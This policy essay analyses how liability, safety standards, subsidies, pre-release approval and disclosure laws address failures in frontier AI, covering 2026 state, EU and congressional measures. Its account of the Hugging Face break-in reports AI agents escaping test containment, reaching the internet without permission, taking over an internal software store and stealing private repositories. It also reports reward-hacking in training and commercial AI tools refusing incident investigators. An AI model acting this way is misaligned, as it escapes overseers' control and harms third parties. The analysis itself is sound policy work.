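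| A model gives serious help towards a biological weapon | All four | Approval before release, minimum safeguards for every developer, confidential test reports | Models that wrongly pass the tests or come from outside the law's reach |
| Safety research that rivals can copy | External benefit, collective action problem | Subsidies and prizes | Other spending that companies label as safety research |
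| A model that anyone can download | Externality, and for the most capable models a tail catastrophe | Tests before release, liability for a careless decision to release | Copies already in circulation |

### The Hugging Face break-in

The externality in this case fell on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

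There was also an information asymmetry, because OpenAI had seen warning signs that outsiders did not know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. In early July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, so it made repairs and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

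Part of the information problem was inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the trouble in early July did not realise how the agents had been communicating with one another. Publishing more for outsiders would not have fixed that, but a duty to report near misses might have helped, because someone at the company would have had to collect the warnings and judge them together.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators should start from management decisions such as the restart, and that talk of rogue agents helps the company present the break-in as unforeseeable. Management decisions are the right starting point for deciding who should pay, but preventing a repeat also requires knowing why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar cheating.

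A race between developers may also have contributed, but this is less clear. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models broke into real systems during tests. Competition could explain such a widespread lapse, but so could shared overconfidence. In its account, OpenAI does not say that competition led it to restart the tests.

Liability looked well suited to this case, since the victim knew who was responsible and OpenAI could pay. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for security research, as TechSpot reports. Deterrence weakens as much when the victim has other priorities as when it cannot find the culprit. Criminal law may not fill the gap, because the main American computer-crime statute requires intent and, as Mondaq points out, no human at OpenAI intended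 the attack.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group asked the court to prevent a repeat of the hack, and OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). American courts usually require a private plaintiff to show an injury of its own, which may be difficult for an advocacy group.

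A state attorney general has an easier path. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to make it change its practices (Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). A court order requiring those changes would work more like a containment standard than like damages, but a judge would write it instead of an expert agency.

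### Help towards a biological weapon

A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen involves all four failures. The victims would be strangers to the developer, and the developer knows the model's test results before anyone else does. Strong safeguards take time and annoy legitimate biologists, so a developer may lose customers by adopting them alone. If the model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage would exceed what any developer could pay.

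An attacker can also choose among models. Suppose four developers' models each block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 60 percent. An attacker who tries each model once, with independent results, gets help 42 percent of the time. If the four careful developers improve to 99.9 percent, the figure falls only to 40 percent. If instead the fifth improves to 99 percent and the other four stay there, it falls to 5 percent.

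The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem in 1983 with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. A landowner gains nothing by building higher than the neighbours. The remedy is a minimum height for every stretch, which for AI means safeguards that every developer must have before release.

Disclosure needs more care here than in the Hugging Face case. Officials should see the full test results, but attackers could use a published ranking of how much each model helps with pathogens to choose one. Screening synthetic DNA orders would help reduce the risk from dangerous models that an approval system missed or could not reach.

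### Safety research that rivals share

Published safety research is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Unlike a sea wall, which fails if any section does, it needs only one success, since every developer can adopt a method that one of them discovers.

Suppose a research project costs $40 million. Its result would make five developers' products more reliable, which is worth $10 million to each developer, and would prevent $100 million of harm to outsiders, caused in equal shares by the five companies' models. The total benefit is $150 million, but a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $30 million.

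Full liability would help without solving the problem. Each developer would save another $20 million in damages, for a total gain of $30 million, which is still less than the cost. A subsidy can close the gap, and liability reduces the subsidy needed:

| | Gain to the developer that pays | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10 million | 75 percent of the cost |
| Full liability | $30 million | 25 percent of the cost |

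The five developers could also split the cost, at $8 million each, but each would prefer the others to pay. Companies that share research directly may also worry about antitrust law. Dean Ball suggests that a government or private body could act as the go-between.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding safety through tax credits for safety research, rebates for customers who choose certified models, preference in government purchasing, and medals. He would also let developers patent safety methods if they license them to everyone at modest royalties. Because rewards do not restrict anyone, he thinks they could pass in Washington when mandates cannot. He also expects the research they fund to help legislators write better mandates later.

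His main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for working on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs have since been approved. The credit originally covered half the cost of testing a drug in patients. In the example above, a credit of that size would be enough only with full liability. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit alone does not explain the approvals, and an AI safety method has no comparable market of its own.

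The evidence on prestige is weaker. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal recognition programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but safe workplaces are the most likely to apply.

Arbel considers the most serious objection to be that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. He replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities and would gain little by disguising that work to collect a modest credit. But disguising it can take little effort if a company only has to move an expense to another line of its accounts. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, Daniel Yi Xu and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese tax cut for companies that spent enough on research, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of reported research spending.

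A prize for results would be harder to exploit than a credit for spending. For example, a government could reward a developer for publishing a method of detecting deceptive models, but pay only after outside testers had confirmed that the method worked on several companies' systems. Neither a prize nor a credit would stop a careless developer from ignoring the method, so the government would still have to set a standard afterward.

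### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't monitor users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. This matters most when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is.

Suppose a model brings users $200 million of benefits a year for ten years, with a 10 percent chance that it also causes $3 billion of harm a year. The first year shows whether the model is harmful. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it after that year if it is.

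| | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw it | −$100 million | +$1.62 billion | +$1.52 billion |
| Anyone can download it | −$100 million | −$900 million | −$1 billion |

The same model can be worth releasing in closed form but not openly. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before an open release and test the model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards.

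The table leaves out the extra benefits of openness, which can be large. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own computers, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and helped contain the breach, according to TechSpot. Delangue and Nvidia's chief executive, along with more than twenty other companies, have urged the American government to support open models rather than restrict them (Fortune, 2026). They have a commercial interest, but the GLM example supports their position.

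Liability is awkward here because several companies may share the blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in a third company's cloud, and the agent harms someone else. Ball argues that any liability rule would in practice make developers of open models pay however careful they were, because they could always have taken the stronger precaution of keeping the model closed. That overstates the problem, because a negligence court asks whether a precaution was reasonable, and the benefits of openness count in the developer's favour. His argument is stronger for models with very dangerous abilities, where keeping the model closed may be the only adequate precaution.

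No regulatory instrument can recover the copies of a model after an open release. Lawfare describes the export controls that cut off Anthropic's models in June as a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems, but the controls worked only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once a model is openly released, a government can only reduce the damage, for instance by helping companies fix vulnerable software. Openly released models also increasingly come from Chinese developers that American law does not govern.

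### How instruments weaken one another

A government that uses several instruments to address several failures has to consider how they interact. Liability can make developers less candid. OpenAI published a long technical report on the break-in, and Nguyen and colleagues used it to argue that managers had ignored warnings. Fortune (2026) described the affair as a PR crisis that was costing OpenAI millions, but also reported that many people praised the company's openness. A developer that saw this might write less down.

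But candour does not always lead to more lawsuits. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new claims then fell by about a third. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. An AI developer also has more to fear from admitting fault than a hospital does, since its rivals, investors and regulators will read whatever it tells a victim. The Michigan result still suggests a developer gains by pairing an admission with an offer to pay.

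A weak standard can undermine liability if obeying it becomes a complete legal defence. The developer in the earlier example could spend $20 million to cut its chance of causing $1 billion of harm from 4 percent to 1 percent. Suppose a $5 million measure would cut the chance to 3 percent, and the law requires only that measure.

| Developer's choice | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to outsiders | Its total under strict liability | Its total if compliance is a full defence |
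|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measure | $5 million | $30 million | $35 million | $5 million |
| Full precaution | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |

The developer takes the full precaution under strict liability alone, but if complying with the standard is a defence, it takes only the cheap measure and expected harm to outsiders triples.

American courts usually treat compliance with regulation as evidence of care, not as a complete defence, but Congress can change that. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device bars many suits under state law over its safety. A year later it refused to give drug makers similar protection for the warnings on their labels. A law that licenses AI models should specify whether a licence bars such suits, so that developers and victims don't have to wait years for the courts to decide.

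Licences can also shelter incumbents. Keeping newcomers out may ease the race between developers, but it leaves the government dependent on fewer companies for its knowledge of the technology. LawAI suggests keeping costs down by having a rule take effect only once an automated system can check compliance cheaply and accurately, for example at no more than $10,000 a model with error rates of 1 percent or less. That condition would suit rules on paperwork and routine security checks. It is a poor trigger for rules on biological weapons, because a dangerous model may arrive before anyone has a test that accurate.

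### How they cover each other's gaps

Regulation can make liability work better by giving courts a standard of care. If a developer breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as Lawfare explains. Even a victim who can't prove how a model should have been trained may easily prove that the developer failed to keep logs the law required.

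In a 1990 article, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson asked whether liability and safety regulation are substitutes or complements. They started from the premise that companies often do not know how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty can lead a company to take too little care, if it thinks it will probably escape blame, or too much, if a little extra care protects it against an unlucky verdict.

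They showed that a minimum standard can correct the first error. They also found that when a government combines the standard with liability, the minimum may need to be lower than the level of care best for society, because liability gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum. This result suits frontier AI, where nobody can yet write a complete standard. A legislature could require secure test environments and reliable logs, and leave courts to decide whether a developer should have done more. But if compliance with the minimum is a full defence against liability, developers lose that reason to exceed it.

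This argument depends on developers being able to pay damages and victims being willing to sue. For an epidemic, liability gives developers very little reason to exceed the regulatory minimum, so that minimum has to be as strict as society needs.

### Testing and approval when developers are optimistic

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines a different weakness of liability: a developer that can pay for the harm but underestimates it. The paper models one developer over two periods. The developer may release an AI model to some users in the first period, learn from the results, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about harm to outsiders, and the regulator cannot observe its beliefs.

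Each user gains *v* from the model and imposes an expected harm *h* on each of *N* households and on the developer. Release benefits society if *v* is at least (*N* + 1) × *h*. An unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases whenever *v* is at least *h*. If it must pay for all the harm afterwards, it correctly compares *v* with (*N* + 1) × *h*, but it uses its own estimate of *h*. Suppose *v* is $100, society expects total harm of $150 per user and the developer expects $60. The developer releases the model even under full liability.

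A charge in advance can use society's estimate. It can get the final release decision right, but it generally gets the size of the test wrong. In their model, the best number of test users when risk is high is

*κ* × (*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*

Here *κ* is the number of users at which a test is certain to be informative, and a lower *α* means that small tests reveal more. Λ is the value of what the test may reveal divided by the cost of exposing one more user. An optimistic developer thinks the test will probably clear the model for sale, so it overestimates Λ. If *α* is one half and the developer's Λ is twice society's, the developer tests on four times as many people as it should. The regulator could correct the charge if it knew the developer's beliefs, but the developer would exaggerate its worries to pay less.

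The solution is for the regulator to limit the size of the test and then approve or refuse full release. This gives the best result whatever the developer believes, even when the developer cannot pay for all the harm.

The model assumes that the regulator can interpret the test and will act on society's view of the risk. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users and that the regulator can reverse a release. But the internal AI model that drove the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and nobody can reverse an open release. The argument for approval therefore holds best for AI models that a company runs for its customers, and internal tests need separate containment rules.

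### Liability when some harms are extreme

Chen et al. assume that AI products cause ordinary losses to third parties and create a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. A company chooses how much autonomy to give its product and how much to spend on research that reduces risk. Chen et al. find that making the company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can curb excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research when the research addresses AI's general risk. But no liability rule is fully efficient when the research is aimed at extreme risk, and regulation that limits such risk can do better.

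For example, suppose extra autonomy adds $10 million of expected ordinary harm and $30 million of expected extreme harm, and the company would pay only for the ordinary part. If courts multiply ordinary damages by four, the company expects to pay the full $40 million and makes the right choice about autonomy. Now suppose it could halve the extreme risk with research that leaves ordinary accidents unchanged. The research would prevent $15 million of expected harm, but the company would still expect to pay $40 million, so it has no financial reason to do the research.

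The punitive damages Weil proposes would give developers little reason to take precautions that prevent a catastrophe but none of the smaller incidents that bring cases to court. A subsidy could pay for research into such precautions, and a regulator could require some of it.

The two models reach similar conclusions about extreme risk for different reasons. Approval helps in the first model because developers are too optimistic, and regulation helps in the second because liability cannot fully cover the largest harms. A frontier developer may well have both problems. Neither model fully captures a race, in which a developer with accurate beliefs and ample assets might still hurry.

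### Ball's exchange

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes combining standards and liability by giving developers protection from some tort claims if they meet safety standards. A government commission would license private bodies to write the standards and audit developers once a year. Certification would be voluntary, and victims could not sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

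A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also would not cover a company's own use of its models. In April 2025, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Under this exclusion, OpenAI would have had no protection over Hugging Face. Legislators could also end or weaken the protection for incidents above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

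Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made a call. He also thinks that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first real safety rules, one unusual case at a time, and that legal fees and other costs consume about half of what defendants pay.

The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse on its own servers, whereas a phone company does not train its network to refuse fraudulent calls. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. They did not get it in exchange for voluntary certification.

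If developers were liable only for gross negligence, a criminal could use a merely careless developer's model to empty someone's bank account, and the victim could sue only the criminal, who is often impossible to find. It may be fair to accept this to keep models useful to honest people, but a compensation fund paid for by certified developers would be fairer.

To discourage lenient certifiers, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but those who had already joined one would also have a reason to keep quiet about another client's violations, since exposing them could end the protection of every client. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. A smaller penalty would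 be more credible. For example, certifiers could post a large bond and forfeit part of it for each violation they overlooked.

Offering developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for meeting costlier standards works least well against catastrophes, because the protection is worth little to a developer that expects to pay little. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion epidemic, the developer expected to pay only $20 million. It would not accept costlier standards on biological weapons to avoid paying that amount, though it might accept them to avoid thousands of ordinary fraud claims.

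Ball mentions a softer version in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could prove otherwise. He warns that some developers would then decline to join. This version is still better for ordinary misuse, because developers would have a reason to deal with dangers they knew of but the standard had missed. For biological weapons, the safeguards should be compulsory, whether or not a developer wants the certificate.

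## Laws and bills of 2026 tested against the four failures

No American statute yet specifies which safeguards frontier developers must adopt against biological weapons or any other catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risks they find. Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

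### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a stricter version of the same law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the act's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to what it finds, protects its models' parameters and manages models it uses only in-house. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal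 use, normally every three months.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

New York began with a tougher law, the original RAISE Act of December 2025, which prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm (AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law closely follows California's and does not ban dangerous releases (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment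 also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

Illinois added an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

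| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
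| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate in the state without registering. The state checks only that a developer has filed its details and paid its share of the costs. Unlike a licensing law, neither act lets officials turn a company away because its models are dangerous. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day.

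### What the state duties correct

Most of these duties address the information asymmetry. Public frameworks and risk summaries help business customers compare developers. The confidential summaries matter more for hidden conduct, because they cover internal models, such as the one that was the main attacker in the Hugging Face break-in.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest here. It prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the act, not whether its models are safe. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, so officials may know less than the auditor about the company they supervise.

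All three acts penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This is the closest they come to a safety standard. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The acts can make a company explain a change like the one Anthropic made to its safety policy in February 2026, but they can't prevent it. If competition led every developer to weaken its framework, each could truthfully cite its rivals' behaviour as the justification, so the acts do almost nothing to solve the collective action problem.

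The acts also do little about externalities. They give victims no new right to sue, and the New York and Illinois acts are explicit about this. They leave existing rights in place, so a victim can still bring a negligence case and might use a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. This would replace liability with disclosure, which does far less for the people harmed.

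All three laws cover tail catastrophes in their definitions, but their remedies don't address them. A developer could obey all three and still release a model that gives expert help with a pathogen. Its framework must describe how it considers test results before a release, but the developer decides which results would stop one. The developer could publish its summary of the danger on the day it released the model, and the laws give no state official the power to delay the release.

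### Who pays the penalties

Any company that trains a model above the threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and not lie about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three acts mention only large developers, so a start-up that concealed a fatal accident would break the law without facing a fine under these acts. Start-ups are also the companies least able to pay damages, so the exemption removes the threat of fines from companies that liability already deters only weakly. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that the state might then need more legislation.

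The compute threshold creates a second gap, because none of the three acts covers a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The acts themselves provide little deterrence because their fines are small for large developers. In the earlier example, a developer saves $10 million by faking a test. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every lie. New York's original $30 million fine for repeat violations would have deterred it if the state caught more than one lie in three. Prosecutors may be able to count several violations in one episode, and a developer caught lying would also lose customers' trust, which could easily cost more than the fine.

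### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

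These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

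Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws, as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. This description understates the Act's duty to mitigate risk. The duty applies to everyone who sells in the EU, so a developer can't use a careless rival as an excuse to ignore it. That makes it a common limit, but a weak one, because the Act does not specify how much risk may remain. The Act's power to restrict a model addresses tail catastrophes more directly than anything in the state laws, but developers do not need approval before release, and a recall cannot retrieve downloaded copies.

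The Act gives victims no general right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defects regardless of fault. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

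### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Officials can learn a good deal from these reviews about the models developers choose to submit, but the reviews can't restrain a race between developers, because any developer that wants to move faster can skip them.

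Days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required safety frameworks much like California's, but with penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that concealed a faked test for 100 days could owe $100 million. With a penalty that large, a lie that gained the developer $10 million would be unprofitable on average if the government caught more than one in ten such lies.

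On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which came out of the same project. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out its main provisions as introduced:

- Large developers would publish frameworks and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.
- The largest would hire licensed outside verifiers to assess their governance, monitoring and mitigations continuously.
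- An under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The minimum requirements are the most important difference from the state laws. A developer could not lower them to keep up with a rival, so they could address the collective action problem if the under secretary made them demanding. The verifiers would also examine mitigations, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance. The bill went to two House committees and will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

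Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed stronger powers in negotiations over an AI bill. According to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests.

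A duty of care addresses the externality if victims can sue over a breach, but works more like a broad standard if only an agency can enforce it. The power to block releases directly addresses tail catastrophes, but as reported it would not cover an agent that a developer used only inside the company.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The burden of proof is a serious weakness, because an agency might believe that a model had a 5 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic, which would be ample reason to delay it, and still be unable to prove that the danger was imminent.

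Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. They plan bills that would require independent testing and may clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Existing laws leave a larger gap on liability than on testing, but the bills can't move before January 2027, and President Trump could veto them.

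### Laws against failures

| Law or proposal | Externality | Information asymmetry | Collective action problem | Tail catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Existing rights to sue remain | Frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Hardly: each developer sets its own standard | Plans and reports, but no power to stop a release |
| New York RAISE Act | Existing rights to sue remain | As in California, with faster incident reports but no whistleblower protection | Hardly | As in California |
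| Illinois SB 315 | Existing rights to sue remain | As in California, plus annual audits | Hardly | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Left to other law | Documentation, incident reports, official evaluations | Partly: everyone selling in the EU must mitigate risks | Partly: the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Voluntary reviews | No | Only if the developer cooperates |
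| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Not its main purpose | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed verifiers | Partly: federal minimum for frameworks | Verifiers assess mitigations |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Depends on who can enforce the duty of care | Testing, on terms still under negotiation | Partly: one duty for all leading developers | Power to block a release |

### A mismatch or a first step

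The laws in force in the United States rely heavily on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state acts as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Almost all of their requirements concern what a company must disclose, apart from the duty to follow the safety framework it wrote.

Critics can fairly say that disclosure is a poor match for the harms these acts address. The acts define their subject as disasters that kill dozens of people, and California's legislators cited biological attacks and loss of control as reasons for passing SB 53. Published risk summaries do little to protect bystanders from such dangers. State agencies can review the confidential reports they receive and pass them on, but have no authority to act on the danger.

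Legislators may instead have been right to begin with disclosure. Supporters of SB 53 saw it as a critical first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Nobody has a reliable technique for controlling a model's aims, so a detailed standard written in 2025 might have required the wrong thing. Reports burden developers less than such a standard would, and officials could learn enough from them to write better rules. New York's new office can already add reporting requirements without returning to the legislature.

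The right reading depends on the danger. Learning before setting rules is sensible for loss of control, which still has no agreed test. It does not justify having no rules on containment or on tests for help with biological weapons, because a state could already set minimum requirements for both.

The case for learning first also depends on officials learning from incident reports, and the acts define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or a disaster on the scale of the catastrophic-risk definition, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a leading model without triggering the duty to report. The states will publish summaries of the incidents they review, but California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If few incidents meet the definition, the summaries will contain little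 that helps legislators write a better law.

The history of the acts also suggests that legislators chose disclosure partly for political reasons, not simply to learn first. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue for damages, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature had passed a ban on dangerous releases, but negotiations with the governor removed it. Disclosure may have been the best law available, partly because of this opposition, and legislators who want a second step will probably face it again.

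### Federal override of state law

Congress can replace state laws with a national rule (preemption). Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State laws do vary on AI in general, but less on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template. If a developer meets the strictest incident deadline and commissions one audit, the remaining differences are mostly paperwork.

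The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on the use and deployment of AI in place. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state legislation into a maximum.

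An override would affect each failure differently. Congress could improve on the states' disclosure rules, for example with licensed verifiers and daily fines. But states would lose the ability to experiment, as Illinois did when it became the first to require audits. A federal minimum standard would address collective action more securely than state laws that each developer satisfies with its own plan, because it would bind every American developer. The federal government is also better suited to hold a power to block dangerous models, since it has classified knowledge of weapons and can act for the whole country. The Senate draft would combine such a power with an override, which could be a good trade if the power were strong enough to use.

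The greatest danger is to liability. Negligence claims arise under state law, so a broadly worded override might bar them along with state statutes, or leave courts to decide whether it does, as they did for drugs and medical devices. Congress could prevent this with a sentence preserving victims' right to sue. Without that sentence, an override that replaced state disclosure rules with federal ones could leave the information problem unchanged and make the externality worse.

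If an override took effect at once but officials needed two years to write the federal rules, developers would have neither state nor federal duties in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty was in force. The state acts already follow a similar principle. California and New York let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois requires its agency to designate such federal rules, but only if they include comparable independent audits.

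The administration has opposed state bills without waiting for Congress. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia introduced a frontier AI bill in 2026 that died in the state senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join that chamber. Illinois passed its law despite the same opposition, so political pressure can stop some states but is no substitute for a federal statute. When a state bill does die under that pressure, the public gets no federal duty in its place.
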